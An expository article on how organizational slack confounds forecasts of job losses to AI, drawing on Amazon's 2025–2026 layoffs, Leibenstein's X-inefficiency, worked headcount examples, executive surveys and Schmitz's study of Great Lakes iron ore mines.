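# Organizational slack as a confounder in forecasts of AI labor displacement

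## What is organizational slack, and when is a job lost to AI?

Organizational slack is the labor and other resources a firm holds beyond what it needs to produce its current output with its current technology. Organization theorists named it in the 1950s, and scholars have argued since then over whether it is a useful reserve or waste. Slack matters for forecasts of AI's effect on employment because a firm can maintain its output after either cutting slack or handing work to AI, and the two look alike from outside the firm.

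Amazon's layoffs show how difficult it is to tell whether a job was lost to AI. In October 2025 the company announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts. Its head of human resources, Beth Galetti, wrote that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and that Amazon had to become leaner, with fewer layers, according to Axios' *Amazon will cut 14,000 corporate roles, nods to AI-driven changes* (2025). A second round of 16,000 followed in January 2026, and ARY News' *Amazon axes 16,000 jobs as it pushes AI* put the total at nearly a tenth of the corporate workforce. Revenue still beat analysts' forecasts in the last quarter of 2025, which included the first round of cuts, Fortune (2026) reported.

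Amazon's layoffs may not mean that AI now does a tenth of its office work. Two days after the October announcement, Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least" and attributed them to culture (Fortune, 2025). Galetti's January memo did not mention AI, according to CRN's *Amazon Layoffs*. The company has also said that it hired too many people during the pandemic, when, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), its workforce doubled.

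Sales figures alone cannot settle whether AI took over the work, the people who left had little to do, or their colleagues are temporarily working longer hours. Some office work, such as developing a new product or doing a legal review, affects revenue only years later, so its loss would not show in one quarter's results. Departures also lag announcements. In the January round, Amazon gave its US staff 90 days to look for another job inside the company, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Cut 16,000 Corporate Positions to Trim Bureaucracy* (2026).

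The missing figure is the counterfactual, the number of those 30,000 jobs that Amazon would have kept if generative AI had never appeared and everything else had been the same. Researchers cannot observe this number, so they estimate it, usually by comparing firms that use AI with firms that do not. Slack can be a confounder in this comparison, meaning a factor that is related to both AI use and job cuts and so distorts the apparent relation between them. If the firms that hired most freely from 2020 to 2022 also adopted AI earliest, they would cut more jobs than other firms even if their AI did none of the work, and AI would wrongly appear to have caused the difference. Slack can also hide displacement, since tolerant managers may keep employees whose tasks AI has taken over.

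### Slack and X-inefficiency

The standard account of slack comes from *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March. They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers, each of whom must get enough out of it to stay. Slack is whatever the firm has beyond the payments that keep the coalition together, so unneeded jobs are only one form of it. Sigerstad (2004), in *To What Extent Is Slack Conditioned on Munificence?*, lists the forms Cyert and March had in mind: dividends and wages higher than necessary, prices lower than necessary, perks for executives, and departments that grow faster than the revenue they bring in.

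Their definition also doesn't quite suit a jobs forecast. If firing a veteran manager would drive half a department to resign, that manager is necessary to the coalition, even though the firm might produce just as much without the manager's work. The definition in *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting*, a management-science paper, comes closer because it measures slack against the minimum that the assigned tasks require.

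Cyert and March thought that slack builds up in good times, when money comes in faster than the members of the coalition raise their demands, and that firms survive bad times by trimming it. They saw little sign that anyone planned it. If they were right, slack should shrink in lean years, but Amazon's profits had just risen by almost 40%, which seems to count against reading its cuts as slack removal. Sigerstad's results weaken this objection. Among carmakers and their suppliers, how rich or lean the business environment was did little in practice to explain whether slack grew or shrank, and a firm's previous pattern of slack predicted far more. However, he used financial ratios and did not count idle staff.

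Harvey Leibenstein developed a similar idea in economics. Leibenstein (1966), in *Allocative Efficiency vs. "X-Efficiency"*, argued that firms do not always get all they can out of their inputs. X-inefficiency is the gap between a firm's actual costs and the lowest costs at which it could produce the same output. Economists of the time assumed there was no such gap, which left misallocation, meaning resources in the wrong industry or at the wrong price, as the only waste to study. Leibenstein gave several causes of X-inefficiency. Employment contracts leave most of the job to custom and discretion. Managers do not fully know how inputs turn into output, and they cannot buy some of what they need, especially good management. Competitors, unsure of each other, often imitate when they could outdo one another. How hard people work and look for better methods depends on the pressure they feel,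 and where pressure is light, many will trade effort for a quieter life and better relations with colleagues. Years later, Leibenstein, in *This Week's Citation Classic*, put the resulting loss at up to thirty times the loss from misallocation.

One of his cases, a steel plant at Horndal in Sweden, is directly relevant to AI. The plant received no new investment or technology, and its owners kept maintenance to a minimum, yet output per hour worked rose by 2% a year. If the plant had bought a computer in one of those years, its managers could easily have credited the computer with the increase.

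Slack and X-inefficiency overlap, and Leibenstein wrote of firms that allow "a considerable degree of slack" when nothing pushes them. But slack is a stock of resources that can be worth its cost, while X-inefficiency is a cost with no return. An office where everyone is busy copying figures by hand from one system to another has X-inefficiency without any idle staff. An airline that keeps spare crews for storms has slack, and over a whole winter it may well have lower costs than an airline without them. The comparison depends on the period examined. In a week of fine weather the spare crews only add cost, and an outside analyst who had only that week's accounts would call them inefficiency.

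### Why unneeded roles persist

The plainest reason to keep a role that current output does not require is reserve capacity, as with the spare crews. Sigerstad cites the economist Edith Penrose, who held that a firm whose managers are fully occupied with present operations is unlikely to notice new threats or opportunities or be able to respond to them. Reserve capacity is insurance, and legal and compliance posts are mostly insurance too, against fines and lawsuits. Some of these posts hardly count as slack, since a bank that must by law have an anti-money-laundering officer cannot sell its services without one, however little the officer seems to add to output.

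Staff kept for fear of firing costs are harder to classify as useful or wasteful. Economists call it labor hoarding when a firm keeps underused staff through a downturn because dismissing people and hiring again later is expensive. This is sensible insurance if demand returns, but otherwise the firm is paying people only to avoid severance or a dispute. *Slack resources, firm performance, and the institutional context*, a study of 162,633 privately held firms in 26 European countries, found that firms with more spare cash performed better and firms with more spare staff performed worse. The harm from spare staff was greater in countries with stronger employee rights. This would be expected if some firms were stuck with people they would rather let go, but it does not prove that spare staff are waste, because insurance lowers profit in years when it is not needed.

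Managers also keep extra staff for status, since a bigger team can mean a bigger title. *Organizational Slack, Structure, and Learning* (Suzuki, 2013) reports that agency theorists, who study conflicts between managers and shareholders, treat slack in general as waste of this kind. Shareholders have trouble policing it, partly because the people who hold slack have reasons to hide it. Friedberg, in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, describes slack as hidden reserves that let people escape some of the constraints management puts on them.

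Overhiring, meaning hiring beyond what later demand justified, begins as a forecasting mistake. Amazon and other technology firms hired for a surge in online business that they expected to last. Once it is clear that the demand will not come, the extra jobs are waste, but they can remain for years out of inertia. Leibenstein's evidence on inertia came from factories in India and Pakistan where International Labour Organization advisers had installed better methods. When advisers returned a year or more later, some managers had gone back to the old methods. Others had kept the new method in one part of the plant but never extended it to the rest, though they could easily have done so.

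Few jobs are purely wasteful or purely useful. A middle manager's job may exist because of a predecessor's ambition, and the manager may still be the only person who knows how to handle a failed delivery. Studies that compare whole firms also have mixed results. *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing 'Tough' Environments* (Bradley, 2010) describes some research that finds slack harmful, some that finds it helpful, and some that partly reconciles the two by showing that the effect changes as slack grows. A firm that removes slack may therefore become more efficient, or it may lose its ability to handle problems and not find out until something goes wrong.

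### Four kinds of cut

Task displacement is the loss of a job because AI now does the work. For example, an insurer installs a system that reads claim forms and approves the simple ones, and lays off the clerks who used to do this.

Slack removal means cutting a job that wasn't needed for current output, even without AI. In early 2026, ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, announced layoffs that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said would trim bloat and inefficient layers, according to Fortune. If his description fits the jobs that were cut, cutting them was slack removal.

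AI-triggered slack removal falls between these. AI prompts the cut through pressure, pretext, information or cost, but does not do the work. Suppose a company plans to automate a weekly sales report. While mapping the process, its managers find out that nobody reads the report, so they drop it along with the analyst who wrote it. AI only gave them a reason to look. The example fits Leibenstein's view that firms have a good deal of "intellectual slack", and that it is difficult to tell new knowledge from old knowledge that someone has only now put to use. Cost is the more obvious route at Amazon, which Michigan Public (2025) described as slimming down under investor pressure while it spent heavily on AI. A manager whose job is cut to help pay for data centers has lost it because of AI, even though no AI system does any of that manager's work.

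Pretext is easy to confuse with AI washing, which is attributing to AI a job cut that has other causes. If executives would have made the cut anyway and only cited AI when announcing it, the cut is ordinary slack removal with a misleading label. If talk of AI gave them cover to make a cut that the board or staff would otherwise have resisted, AI was part of the cause.

An anticipatory cut is a job cut or hiring freeze that a firm makes because it expects AI to do the work later. In a June 2025 memo, Jassy told staff that he expected AI to shrink Amazon's corporate workforce over the next few years. Any post that a manager left empty because of that memo would be an anticipatory cut. Meta's layoffs of May 2026 may be a larger example. Meta laid off roughly a tenth of its engineers at a time of record revenue, and Gergely reported in *The Pulse* that the company had wanted to shrink teams by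 60% because of AI.

Two counterfactual questions separate the four, at least on paper.

| Kind of cut | Would the job have gone without AI? | Would the firm need the worker back if it switched its AI off? |
|---|---|---|
| Task displacement | No | Yes |
| Slack removal | Yes | No |
| AI-triggered slack removal | No, or not yet | No |
| Anticipatory cut | No | It may need the worker already, since AI is not yet doing the work |

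Real jobs don't always fit neatly into the table. A clerk may have four hours of real work in an eight-hour day. If software takes over that work and the firm then cuts the job, half of the job was slack and half went to AI, but the statistics will include only one layoff.

### Which cuts count as lost to AI

Whether AI-triggered slack removal counts as job loss to AI depends on the question. An official budgeting for unemployment benefits needs to forecast all the job loss that AI causes, by whatever route, so the cut counts in full because the sales analyst would still have a job without AI. Someone measuring what AI can do should leave it out, because no AI system wrote the report and the number of such cuts depends on how many unread reports firms happened to be producing when AI came along. The same distinction applies to anticipatory cuts, but the firm may have to hire people back if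 the expected system performs worse than expected.

Whether a job is lost to AI also depends on the period of the forecast. A firm that cuts unneeded jobs in 2026 under pressure from AI might otherwise have cut them in the next recession. In a two-year forecast, those jobs are lost to AI, but over ten years AI may have changed only when they were cut.

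## How can slack make a forecast of AI job losses wrong?

Nobody can observe the jobs that firms would have kept without AI, so forecasters start from available information, such as a list of tasks that AI can do or an informed opinion. To turn this into a number of jobs, they have to assume what share of its workers a firm needed in the first place. Most assume, usually without saying so, that it needed all of them.

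A firm's employment, L, is its needed labor, N, plus its slack, S:

L = N + S

Any change in employment is therefore a change in needed labor, a change in slack, or some of both, and AI may be responsible for only part of each. With Δ for "change in":

ΔL = ΔN (from AI) + ΔN (from other causes) + ΔS (from AI) + ΔS (from other causes)

N falls when claims software lets an insurer handle the same claims with fewer clerks. It also falls when the insurer loses a big customer, but only the software's effect belongs in the first term. The AI part of ΔS can be positive or negative. Slack falls if a chief executive who has to show a return on AI orders managers to cut unneeded posts. It rises whenever AI frees up someone's time and the firm neither cuts the job nor finds the person other useful work. The effects of overhiring, recessions and new owners go in the last term.

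Payroll records give only ΔL, which leaves one equation with four unknowns. A forecaster who treats slack as zero or constant drops the last two terms. Any change in slack is then either counted as displacement or missed.

### A firm with 1,000 staff

Suppose a firm employs 1,000 people and needs 850 of them. It brings in AI that saves a tenth of the needed work, while sales stay the same. Needed labor falls by 85, to 765. How many people leave is a separate decision. Here are three possibilities, on the assumption that staff can fill in for one another:

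| Jobs cut | Staff left | Slack left | Staff the firm would have to rehire if it switched its AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235 | 765 | 0 | 85 |
| 100 | 900 | 135 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 235 | 0 |

If the firm cuts 235 jobs, only 85 of them are task displacement. The firm didn't need the other 150 jobs even before it adopted the AI. Attributing all 235 cuts to AI would make its effect look nearly three times as large as it was. The productivity figures would seem to support that claim, because output per employee would rise by 31%, compared with 9% if the firm had cut only the 85 jobs.

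Sometimes the timing of layoffs is a sign of slack. *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (Ma, 2026) describes research on US public companies, some of which began laying people off before they invested in AI, to free up capital for it. AI could hardly have been doing those people's work at the time.

If the firm cuts nobody, an economist who compares it with a similar firm without AI will find the same headcount at both and may well report that AI has had no effect on jobs. But slack has grown from 150 to 235 people. The effect may only show up years later, when a recession reduces profits and the firm lets 235 people go without losing any output. Economists will probably attribute all of those layoffs to the recession.

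After the 100 cuts, the remaining 900 people can produce the same output with the AI, which takes 765 of them, or without it, which takes 850. Comparing sales before and after the cut therefore cannot show whether the AI had any effect. The formula attributes 85 of the lost jobs to the fall in N and 15 to the fall in S, but it only tracks totals, so an outsider who knew every number in the example still couldn't tell how many people AI displaced. If the 100 were project managers with little to do, AI displaced nobody, but if they included 85 clerks whose work the software now does, and the idle project managers can't process claims, AI displaced 85.

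Slack can also make forecasts for later years too high. An analyst who sees 235 jobs go in one year and expects the rate to hold will forecast another 180 losses from the remaining 765. But if AI again saves a tenth of the needed work, only about 77 more people become unneeded, because the old slack is already gone. Slack is finite, so a rate of cutting that draws on it cannot last. Across a whole economy, the slowdown might take years to appear, because firms cut their slack at different times, and a one-time reduction would look like a trend. Slack can build up again, as Cyert and March thought it did in good times, but that gives no reason to expect the same rate of cutting every year.

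### Forecasts built from tasks

An AI exposure score rates how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Researchers usually start with O*NET, the US government's catalog of occupations and their tasks, and have people or language models rate each task. A widely used scheme by Eloundou and colleagues (2024) sorts tasks by whether a language model could halve the time they take at the same quality (described in Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*). The scores depend heavily on which model does the rating. When Yin and colleagues (2026) gave the scheme's instructions word for word to three leading models, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6.

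Ledingham and colleagues built their own AI exposure scores for the UK Civil Service. They took 2.7 million tasks from job adverts published between 2018 and 2026, had eight AI models estimate how much of each task AI could do, and weighted salaries by those estimates. They estimated that about £7.5 billion of work, or 36% of the pay bill, was exposed. They warn against reading this as a saving, since a department may have legal or practical reasons not to hand over a task that AI could do.

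Scores like these cover all employees, including those their firms don't need. A forecaster who applied a 10% score to all 1,000 staff at the firm would predict 100 lost jobs, but the AI takes over the work of only 85 people the firm needed.

The error is bigger for roles that firms never kept for their output. A director may want a deputy mainly because other directors have them. The deputy drafts updates and prepares slides, tasks that would score near the top of any exposure scale. AI could do all of this without putting the job at risk, because that work was never the reason for the job. If the firm later cut the post to save money, the high score would seem to have predicted it. Similarly, the bank's anti-money-laundering officer may have highly exposed tasks, but the law still requires a person in the post.

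Slack can also make exposure scores seem to predict job losses better than they do when researchers test them against employment data. Brookings, the Washington think tank, points out in a review that the occupations most exposed to AI may also be the ones that overhired most in the pandemic, or that suit remote work best. It adds that exposure is different from use, since several clerical occupations have high exposure scores but use AI little so far. Ledingham and colleagues found that Civil Service departments advertised fewer posts in the more exposed roles from the second year after ChatGPT's release. They don't claim that AI was the cause, and the pattern would look the same if those roles had been overstaffed.

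Some economists estimate AI's effect on the whole economy from its effects on individual tasks. Daron Acemoglu (2025) models production as a set of tasks, estimates how much AI would save on the ones it can do, and adds up the savings using Hulten's theorem, which says that an improvement in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's weight. He found that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital, by at most 0.66% over ten years. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, cite this figure alongside Aghion and Bunel's (2024) estimate of 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, which comes from a similar framework. Acemoglu's total works out to about 0.07 points a year, the bottom of that range.

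Neither estimate is a forecast of jobs. Turning productivity into jobs takes a further assumption, for example that firms will use the gain to make the same output with fewer people. In its standard form, the theorem also assumes that firms already produce at the lowest possible cost, so slack and X-inefficiency are zero from the start. Leibenstein attacked this assumption in 1966. If AI pushed firms to shed slack, productivity could rise by more than 0.66% even if Acemoglu were exactly right about the tasks. Because his figure limits only what firms can gain from the work AI does, it doesn't limit the number of jobs they cut because of AI.

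### Forecasts built from opinion

Executives are the only forecasters here who might know how much slack their own firm has. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 of them in the US, UK, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% reported that AI had not changed employment at their firm over the previous three years. For the next three years, they expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% on average, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries. The expected cut was 1.2% in the US and 1.4% in the UK. UK executives had expected 0.8% in early 2025.

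A newer US survey, from March 2026, asked about hiring over the following twelve months. Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Are Firms Spending on AI*, report that executives expected AI to reduce their need for workers with college degrees by 0.8% and for workers without them by 1.1%. The two surveys asked different questions, so their results aren't exactly comparable, but a drop of about 1% in one year would be much faster than 1.2% in three.

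An executive who plans to cut 235 of 1,000 jobs could honestly attribute either 85 or 235 of the cuts to AI, depending on whether removing slack under pressure to save money in the age of AI counts as an effect of AI. The data of Yotzov and colleagues wouldn't show which number the executive chose. They offered five bands for the answer and counted every cut of more than 5% as 7.5%, so a firm that expects to lose 8.5% of its staff and one that expects to lose 23.5% would be recorded identically. Brookings adds that executives have a reason to credit AI too often, since a chief executive can take more pride in a hiring freeze caused by AI than in one that makes up for overhiring. Executives are probably less tempted to do this in a central bank's survey than in a press release.

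How firms expect to shrink also matters. Yotzov and colleagues asked some of the UK executives who foresaw job losses how they would happen, and the executives expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. A firm that shrinks this way loses whoever happens to resign or retire, and many of them will have been doing work the firm needs. If someone with a fairly empty job takes over that work, the firm removes slack without dismissing anyone. Applicants who never get an offer bear the loss, and layoff counts don't include them.

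The 90% who saw no effect may include many firms like the one that cut nobody. Baslandze and colleagues found a hint of this when they surveyed nearly 750 US executives, mostly finance chiefs. On average, the executives thought AI had raised output per worker by 1.8% in 2025, but their estimates of AI's effects on revenue and headcount imply a gain of only 0.6%. Baslandze and colleagues think the missing revenue is delayed, and that some of the gain is in quality, which revenue doesn't yet reflect. Growing slack would produce the same gap, because staff would finish their work sooner while the firm sold no more and kept everyone. The gains executives reported for 2025 roughly match, sector by sector, the gains implied by their answers for 2026, which favors the explanation that revenue lags by a year. But the 2026 figures were expectations, and optimistic ones would produce the same match.

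These executives expected AI to reduce total employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, and by 0.7% at firms with at least 500 staff. The May 2026 version of the paper, by Baslandze and colleagues, still has small declines overall.

The latest long-range forecast from a panel of experts, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), covers AI capabilities but not jobs. The panelists predicted when most of them would agree that AI can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The AI would have to do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, 2050 as the likely date. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate prediction,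 gave 2047. It is hard to forecast job losses from these dates, because the definition covers only "economically useful" tasks and a forecaster would have to estimate how much of professionals' work is useful.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* is a working paper on a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 69 economists, 52 AI experts and several hundred others, which ended in February 2026. The survey's main jobs measure is labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. The median respondent in every group expected only small declines, in line with demographic change. The economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of very rapid AI progress. In that scenario they expected participation to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs.

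The economists said AI could advance a lot and change the economy only a little because of slow adoption, an aging population and shortages of energy and chips. Slack could also limit AI's effect on the economy for a time, if firms bought better AI every year and kept the same people. Labor force participation misses some displacement, because a manager who loses a job and looks for another is still in the labor force.

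Leaders of AI companies make the most dramatic predictions. *What is really happening to jobs*, a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could take one in two white-collar jobs and that unemployment could reach 20%. In the 2025 interview that made the prediction famous, Amodei spoke only of entry-level white-collar jobs. His prediction is a judgment about how capable AI will become and how fast firms will use it, with no published model that anyone could check for slack.

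Slack makes a prediction of job losses like Amodei's easier to fulfill. A firm that needs all 1,000 of its staff can halve its workforce and maintain its output only if AI saves half the work. If the firm needs only 850 of them, AI has to save about 41%. The job losses he predicted could therefore happen even if AI is less capable than his prediction implies.

### Why saved hours don't become cut posts one for one

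The example of the 1,000 staff assumes that saving a tenth of the work reduces the number of people needed by a tenth. Ledingham and colleagues give reason to doubt this. In the Civil Service, differences between tasks within the same role accounted for 65% of the variation in exposure, while profession and grade together explained only 4%. AI would therefore tend to take over a few tasks in many jobs. If it saves ten people a tenth of their week each, the department gains one person's time, but it can't cut a job until it redistributes that person's remaining work among the other nine.

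To explore what redistribution might look like, the researchers had a language model redesign 10,000 roles. Administration fell from 30.0% of working time to 24.6%. Assurance, which includes checking AI output, rose from 8.7% to 14.5%, slightly more than the cut in administration. The model also tended to fill spare time with routine reporting and monitoring.

Some of that new work is needed labor. If software drafts pension letters, someone has to check them. But monitoring reports that a team writes because it now has time are slack, even if everyone looks busy, and headcounts and timesheets don't separate the two. Suppose that necessary checking takes up a third of the time saved at the firm with 1,000 staff. Needed labor then falls by about 57 instead of 85. A firm that cuts 235 people based on the original estimate will be 28 short, and it may not find out until the mistakes surface.

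The model also redesigned 80 whole teams, this time with a smaller headcount. It merged overlapping roles, so the number of distinct roles fell by 17.7% while headcount fell by 6.4%, with the losses in junior and middle grades. The 6.4% should not be used as a rate for converting exposed work into lost posts, because the researchers built the reduction in headcount into the exercise and no department has carried out the redesigns. But the gap between the two figures shows that counting abolished job titles can overstate job losses.

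SIEPR mentions bottlenecks as another obstacle. If a lawyer has to approve every contract, drafting contracts twice as fast makes the lawyer's queue longer. The firm signs no more contracts than before, and the drafters have more slack until someone reorganizes the work.

### If cheaper output raises demand

The example also holds sales fixed, which may be its least realistic assumption. If AI makes a product cheaper to produce, the firm can lower its price and sell more, and it needs people to make the extra output. With AI, the firm needs 765 people for its old level of sales. If sales grow by 11%, it needs 850 again. It may still cut 150 jobs, but all of those cuts would remove slack, and a forecast of 85 displaced workers would be wrong even though the estimate of what the AI can do was right. If sales grow by 31%, all 1,000 people have work to do, so the slack disappears without layoffs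 and the payroll data show no change.

Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over three years, raise output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%, so they expected roughly half of the productivity gain to go into selling more. But they answered only for their own firms. Barrero and colleagues note that such surveys miss companies that don't exist yet and the extra spending that comes from higher real incomes, so they think their own estimates of AI's effect on employment are too pessimistic. In a study cited by SIEPR, firms that adopted AI increased employment by 10% over the next two years, although the firms that bought the most AI may have been growing anyway.

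The objection is strong against forecasts that go straight from tasks to jobs, but it depends on savings that firms with slack may never make. A firm that keeps all 1,000 people has the same wage bill as before, plus the cost of the AI, so it has no reason to lower its price. Even if demand rises for some other reason, the firm can meet it without hiring anyone until its sales have grown by 31%.

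## How much unneeded labor do firms carry?

The example of a 1,000-person firm with 150 unneeded workers used an assumed figure. Real firms don't report how many workers they don't need. Their accounts show labor costs, but whether the workers are needed is a matter of opinion even within the firm. Economists have mostly inferred the amount of unneeded labor from productivity, either by studying what happens when a plant reorganizes or by comparing plants that make the same product.

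If output per worker rises by a fraction p, the firm could have made its old output without a fraction p/(1 + p) of its workers, and that fraction is its slack. A 25% gain means a fifth of the staff were surplus, and a doubling means half were. This works only if the plant got no new technology and people didn't just work harder. Most disputes over the evidence are about those conditions.

### Leibenstein's factories

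Leibenstein's 1966 case for X-inefficiency rests on the contrast between very small estimates of what misallocation costs and some very large numbers. Arnold Harberger had estimated the loss from monopoly in the US in 1929 at 0.07% of national product. Estimates of the loss from tariffs in European countries ranged from 0.05% to, at most, 1% for Britain. Leibenstein remarked that in nearly every case a country would make up the loss in about a month of growth. The exception was Harberger's estimate of 9 to 15% for Chile, which came from deliberately extreme assumptions.

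Estimated losses from monopoly pricing are small partly because what customers overpay, the monopolist gains. The economy as a whole loses only on the sales that no longer happen, and that loss is half the price increase multiplied by the fall in quantity. Leibenstein made the generous assumptions that monopolies produce half of national output and charge 20% too much, and that each 1% on the price cuts sales by 1.5%. Sales then fall by 30%, and the loss is ½ × 0.20 × 0.30 on half of national output, or 1.5% of national income. With a markup of 8%, which he thought closer to the truth, the loss is about 0.24%.

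Excess cost, by contrast, applies to every unit a firm makes. Leibenstein noted that if a third of industries were monopolies, and weak competitive pressure raised their costs by just 0.3%, the waste would equal a typical estimate of the loss from misallocation.

Leibenstein's evidence that costs run much higher than that came mainly from the International Labour Organization (ILO), whose advisers visited factories and workshops in Asia and the Middle East. They rearranged plant layouts, changed how materials moved, cut waste or introduced payment by results, all without adding capital. Output per worker rose by 44% in locomotive maintenance in Thailand, 75% in refrigerator assembly in Israel and 100% in chair assembly in Burma, so the same output needed 31%, 43% and 50% less labor. Some gains were small, such as 5% at a Thai cigarette maker. In Britain, a study of 600 consulting jobs found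 an average productivity gain of 53%. Leibenstein also cited two Egyptian oil refineries less than half a mile apart. For years, one produced nearly twice as much per worker as the other, until new managers began improving the weaker one with the same workforce.

Leibenstein called the evidence "spotty" and said that nobody had shown these plants to be typical. The misallocation figures describe whole economies, while the large numbers describe single workshops, and sometimes a single operation within one. If a tenth of an economy could save a quarter of its costs, the national gain would be 2.5%, which is much more than 0.07% but much less than 43%. Leibenstein also took only a few cases per country from a longer table. The underlying reports came from consultants and aid teams, who could study a firm only if its managers let them in. The British average covers only jobs whose results could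 be measured, and obvious successes are probably easier to measure.

Leibenstein recalled in 1982 that the research began when he had a research assistant without enough to do, and the two of them went through consultants' reports that economists normally ignored.

### Stigler's objection

George Stigler replied in *The Xistence of X-Efficiency* (1976) that similar plants do produce very different amounts, but not because of waste. A plant that gets less from the same machines and hours may differ in inputs that nobody measured, such as the quality of its manager or information. Or its workers may be producing something the statistics don't count, such as an easier day. If workers take part of their pay as leisure, a new boss who speeds everyone up gets more output by taking that leisure away. Stigler saw this as trading leisure for output, so it didn't show that the firm had been inefficient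 before.

The general form of the argument, given in Mefford's *X-efficiency* (2017), is that people always maximize something, even if it isn't output, and that competitors will drive out any firm that pursues other goals too often. This argument is difficult to test because any behavior can count as maximizing something.

Leibenstein (1978) replied to Stigler in *X-Inefficiency Xists*, again attributing the inefficiency to open-ended contracts and to people who don't maximize. He rejected ignorance and error, which he took to be Stigler's explanation. The ILO factories that went back to an old method after learning a better one support his view, since they already knew about the better method.

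Most economists sided with Stigler at the time. Perelman (2011), in *Retrospectives*, attributes this to Stigler's "combination of brilliance and bluster" and thinks Leibenstein deserved a better hearing. Frantz (2012), in *Letter to the Editor from Roger Frantz*, notes that Leibenstein never published an original empirical study of X-efficiency, and agrees with Perelman that Stigler offered no evidence against it. Frantz, whom Leibenstein had asked to survey the field, counted more than 100 supportive studies between 1997 and 2011 alone.

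Stigler's objection about unmeasured inputs matters much more to a forecast of jobs than his objection about leisure, which matters more for judging whether society is better off. If a clerk's empty afternoons are a form of pay, the firm could still merge two half-empty jobs and keep its output, though it might have to pay the remaining clerk more. But a plant with worn-out machines needs extra people, and an economist who counts them as slack will overstate how much labor the firm can cut.

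Similarly, *What is X efficiency?* (2016), a short review, accepts that economists should look at information and incentives before they blame waste, but finds plenty of evidence that firms keep costs lower when they face competition. Its main example is a study of iron ore.

### Iron ore on the Great Lakes

Iron ore mining is a good test because the same mines dug the same ore with much the same machines before and after a shock. *What Determines Productivity?* (Schmitz, 2005) examines how the US and Canadian iron ore industries doubled their output per hour within a few years in the 1980s.

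For nearly a century, mines in Minnesota and a few nearby places supplied the steelmakers of the Great Lakes without outside competition. Ore is heavy and cheap, sometimes as little as $10 a ton at the mine, so shipping costs kept foreign ore out. In the late 1970s, Brazilian ore delivered to Chicago would have cost over 20% more than local ore. Then steel production fell sharply in the US and Europe. The price Brazilian mines received for ore bound for Europe dropped by more than 25% between 1982 and 1984, and they began offering ore in Chicago at more than 20% below the local price. The local mines had no control over this, and Schmitz compares it to a sudden tariff cut. Owners mothballed a quarter of Minnesota's mines and temporarily closed the rest while they considered shutting them permanently.

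In Minnesota's pellet mines, which produced 62% of US ore, output per hour showed little trend in the 1970s, but by 1987 it was more than twice its 1980 level. Canadian mines made similar gains and also produced up to 60% more ore per unit of fuel, electricity and supplies, and the threat from Brazilian competition went away.

Schmitz attributes most of the gain to changes in work rules. Before the crisis, a machine operator was not allowed to tighten the machine's bolts, change a fuse or help the repair crew. Repair workers were split into nearly 30 job categories and could do only the repairs in their own category, so a welder might wait for a pipefitter to do something the welder could have done. After the crisis, some mines had only a few categories left, and operators did simple repairs themselves. Some of these changes came through new contracts, and others were voluntary because miners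 could see that their mine might close.

At Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, employment fell by half while output returned to its old level, and repair workers fell from about half of the staff to about a quarter. In a mine of 1,000 people, that would mean cutting 500 repair workers to 125 and 500 others to 375. Minntac's managers had estimated that for every five operators who took on simple maintenance, the mine could do without two repair workers. The union complained that this estimate was too low.

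Schmitz spent much of the paper on the other explanations.

| Other explanation | What Schmitz found |
|---|---|
| The worst mines closed | Closures never supplied more than 7% of Minnesota's gain. Improvement within continuing mines supplied at least 73%. |
| Mines dug less and kept to their best deposits | Most of the mines that stayed open produced at least as much in the late 1980s as in 1980. |
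| New technology | Investment relative to output hit record lows, and Australia and Brazil, the biggest producers, saw little gain in output per hour. |
| More skilled workers | Canadian hours fell by 46% from 1981 to 1990, and by 43% after an adjustment for age and education. |
| Dearer labor led mines to use more equipment | Wages rose much more slowly relative to equipment prices than they had in the 1970s. |
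| Mines bought in work they used to do themselves | Repair parts and outside contractors rose only from 9.3% to 13.6% of what US mines spent on materials. |

He also compared the mines with the US steel industry, which went through real technological change in the same decade. Continuous casting, a much better way to form steel, went from 20% to 67% of production at the big steelmakers. Yet output per hour rose 63% in steel, compared with 103% in iron ore.

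The mines did improve their blasting and start using computers to dispatch trucks, and Schmitz admits that he could not assess every small improvement. An outsider could easily have made the mistake of crediting the dispatch computers with the whole gain, as could have happened at the Horndal steel plant if it had installed a new computer.

Schmitz says work rules account for "most" or "the bulk" of the gain, but he gives no percentage. His Canadian figures show why an exact share is hard to find. Output per hour rose by 78% from 1981 to 1988. That breaks down into a 46% rise in total factor productivity, 10% from more materials per hour and 11% from more capital per hour (1.46 × 1.10 × 1.11 ≈ 1.78). A standard analysis would credit the last two to spending on inputs. Schmitz thinks work rules affected all three, because having fewer workers on the same machines raises capital per hour.

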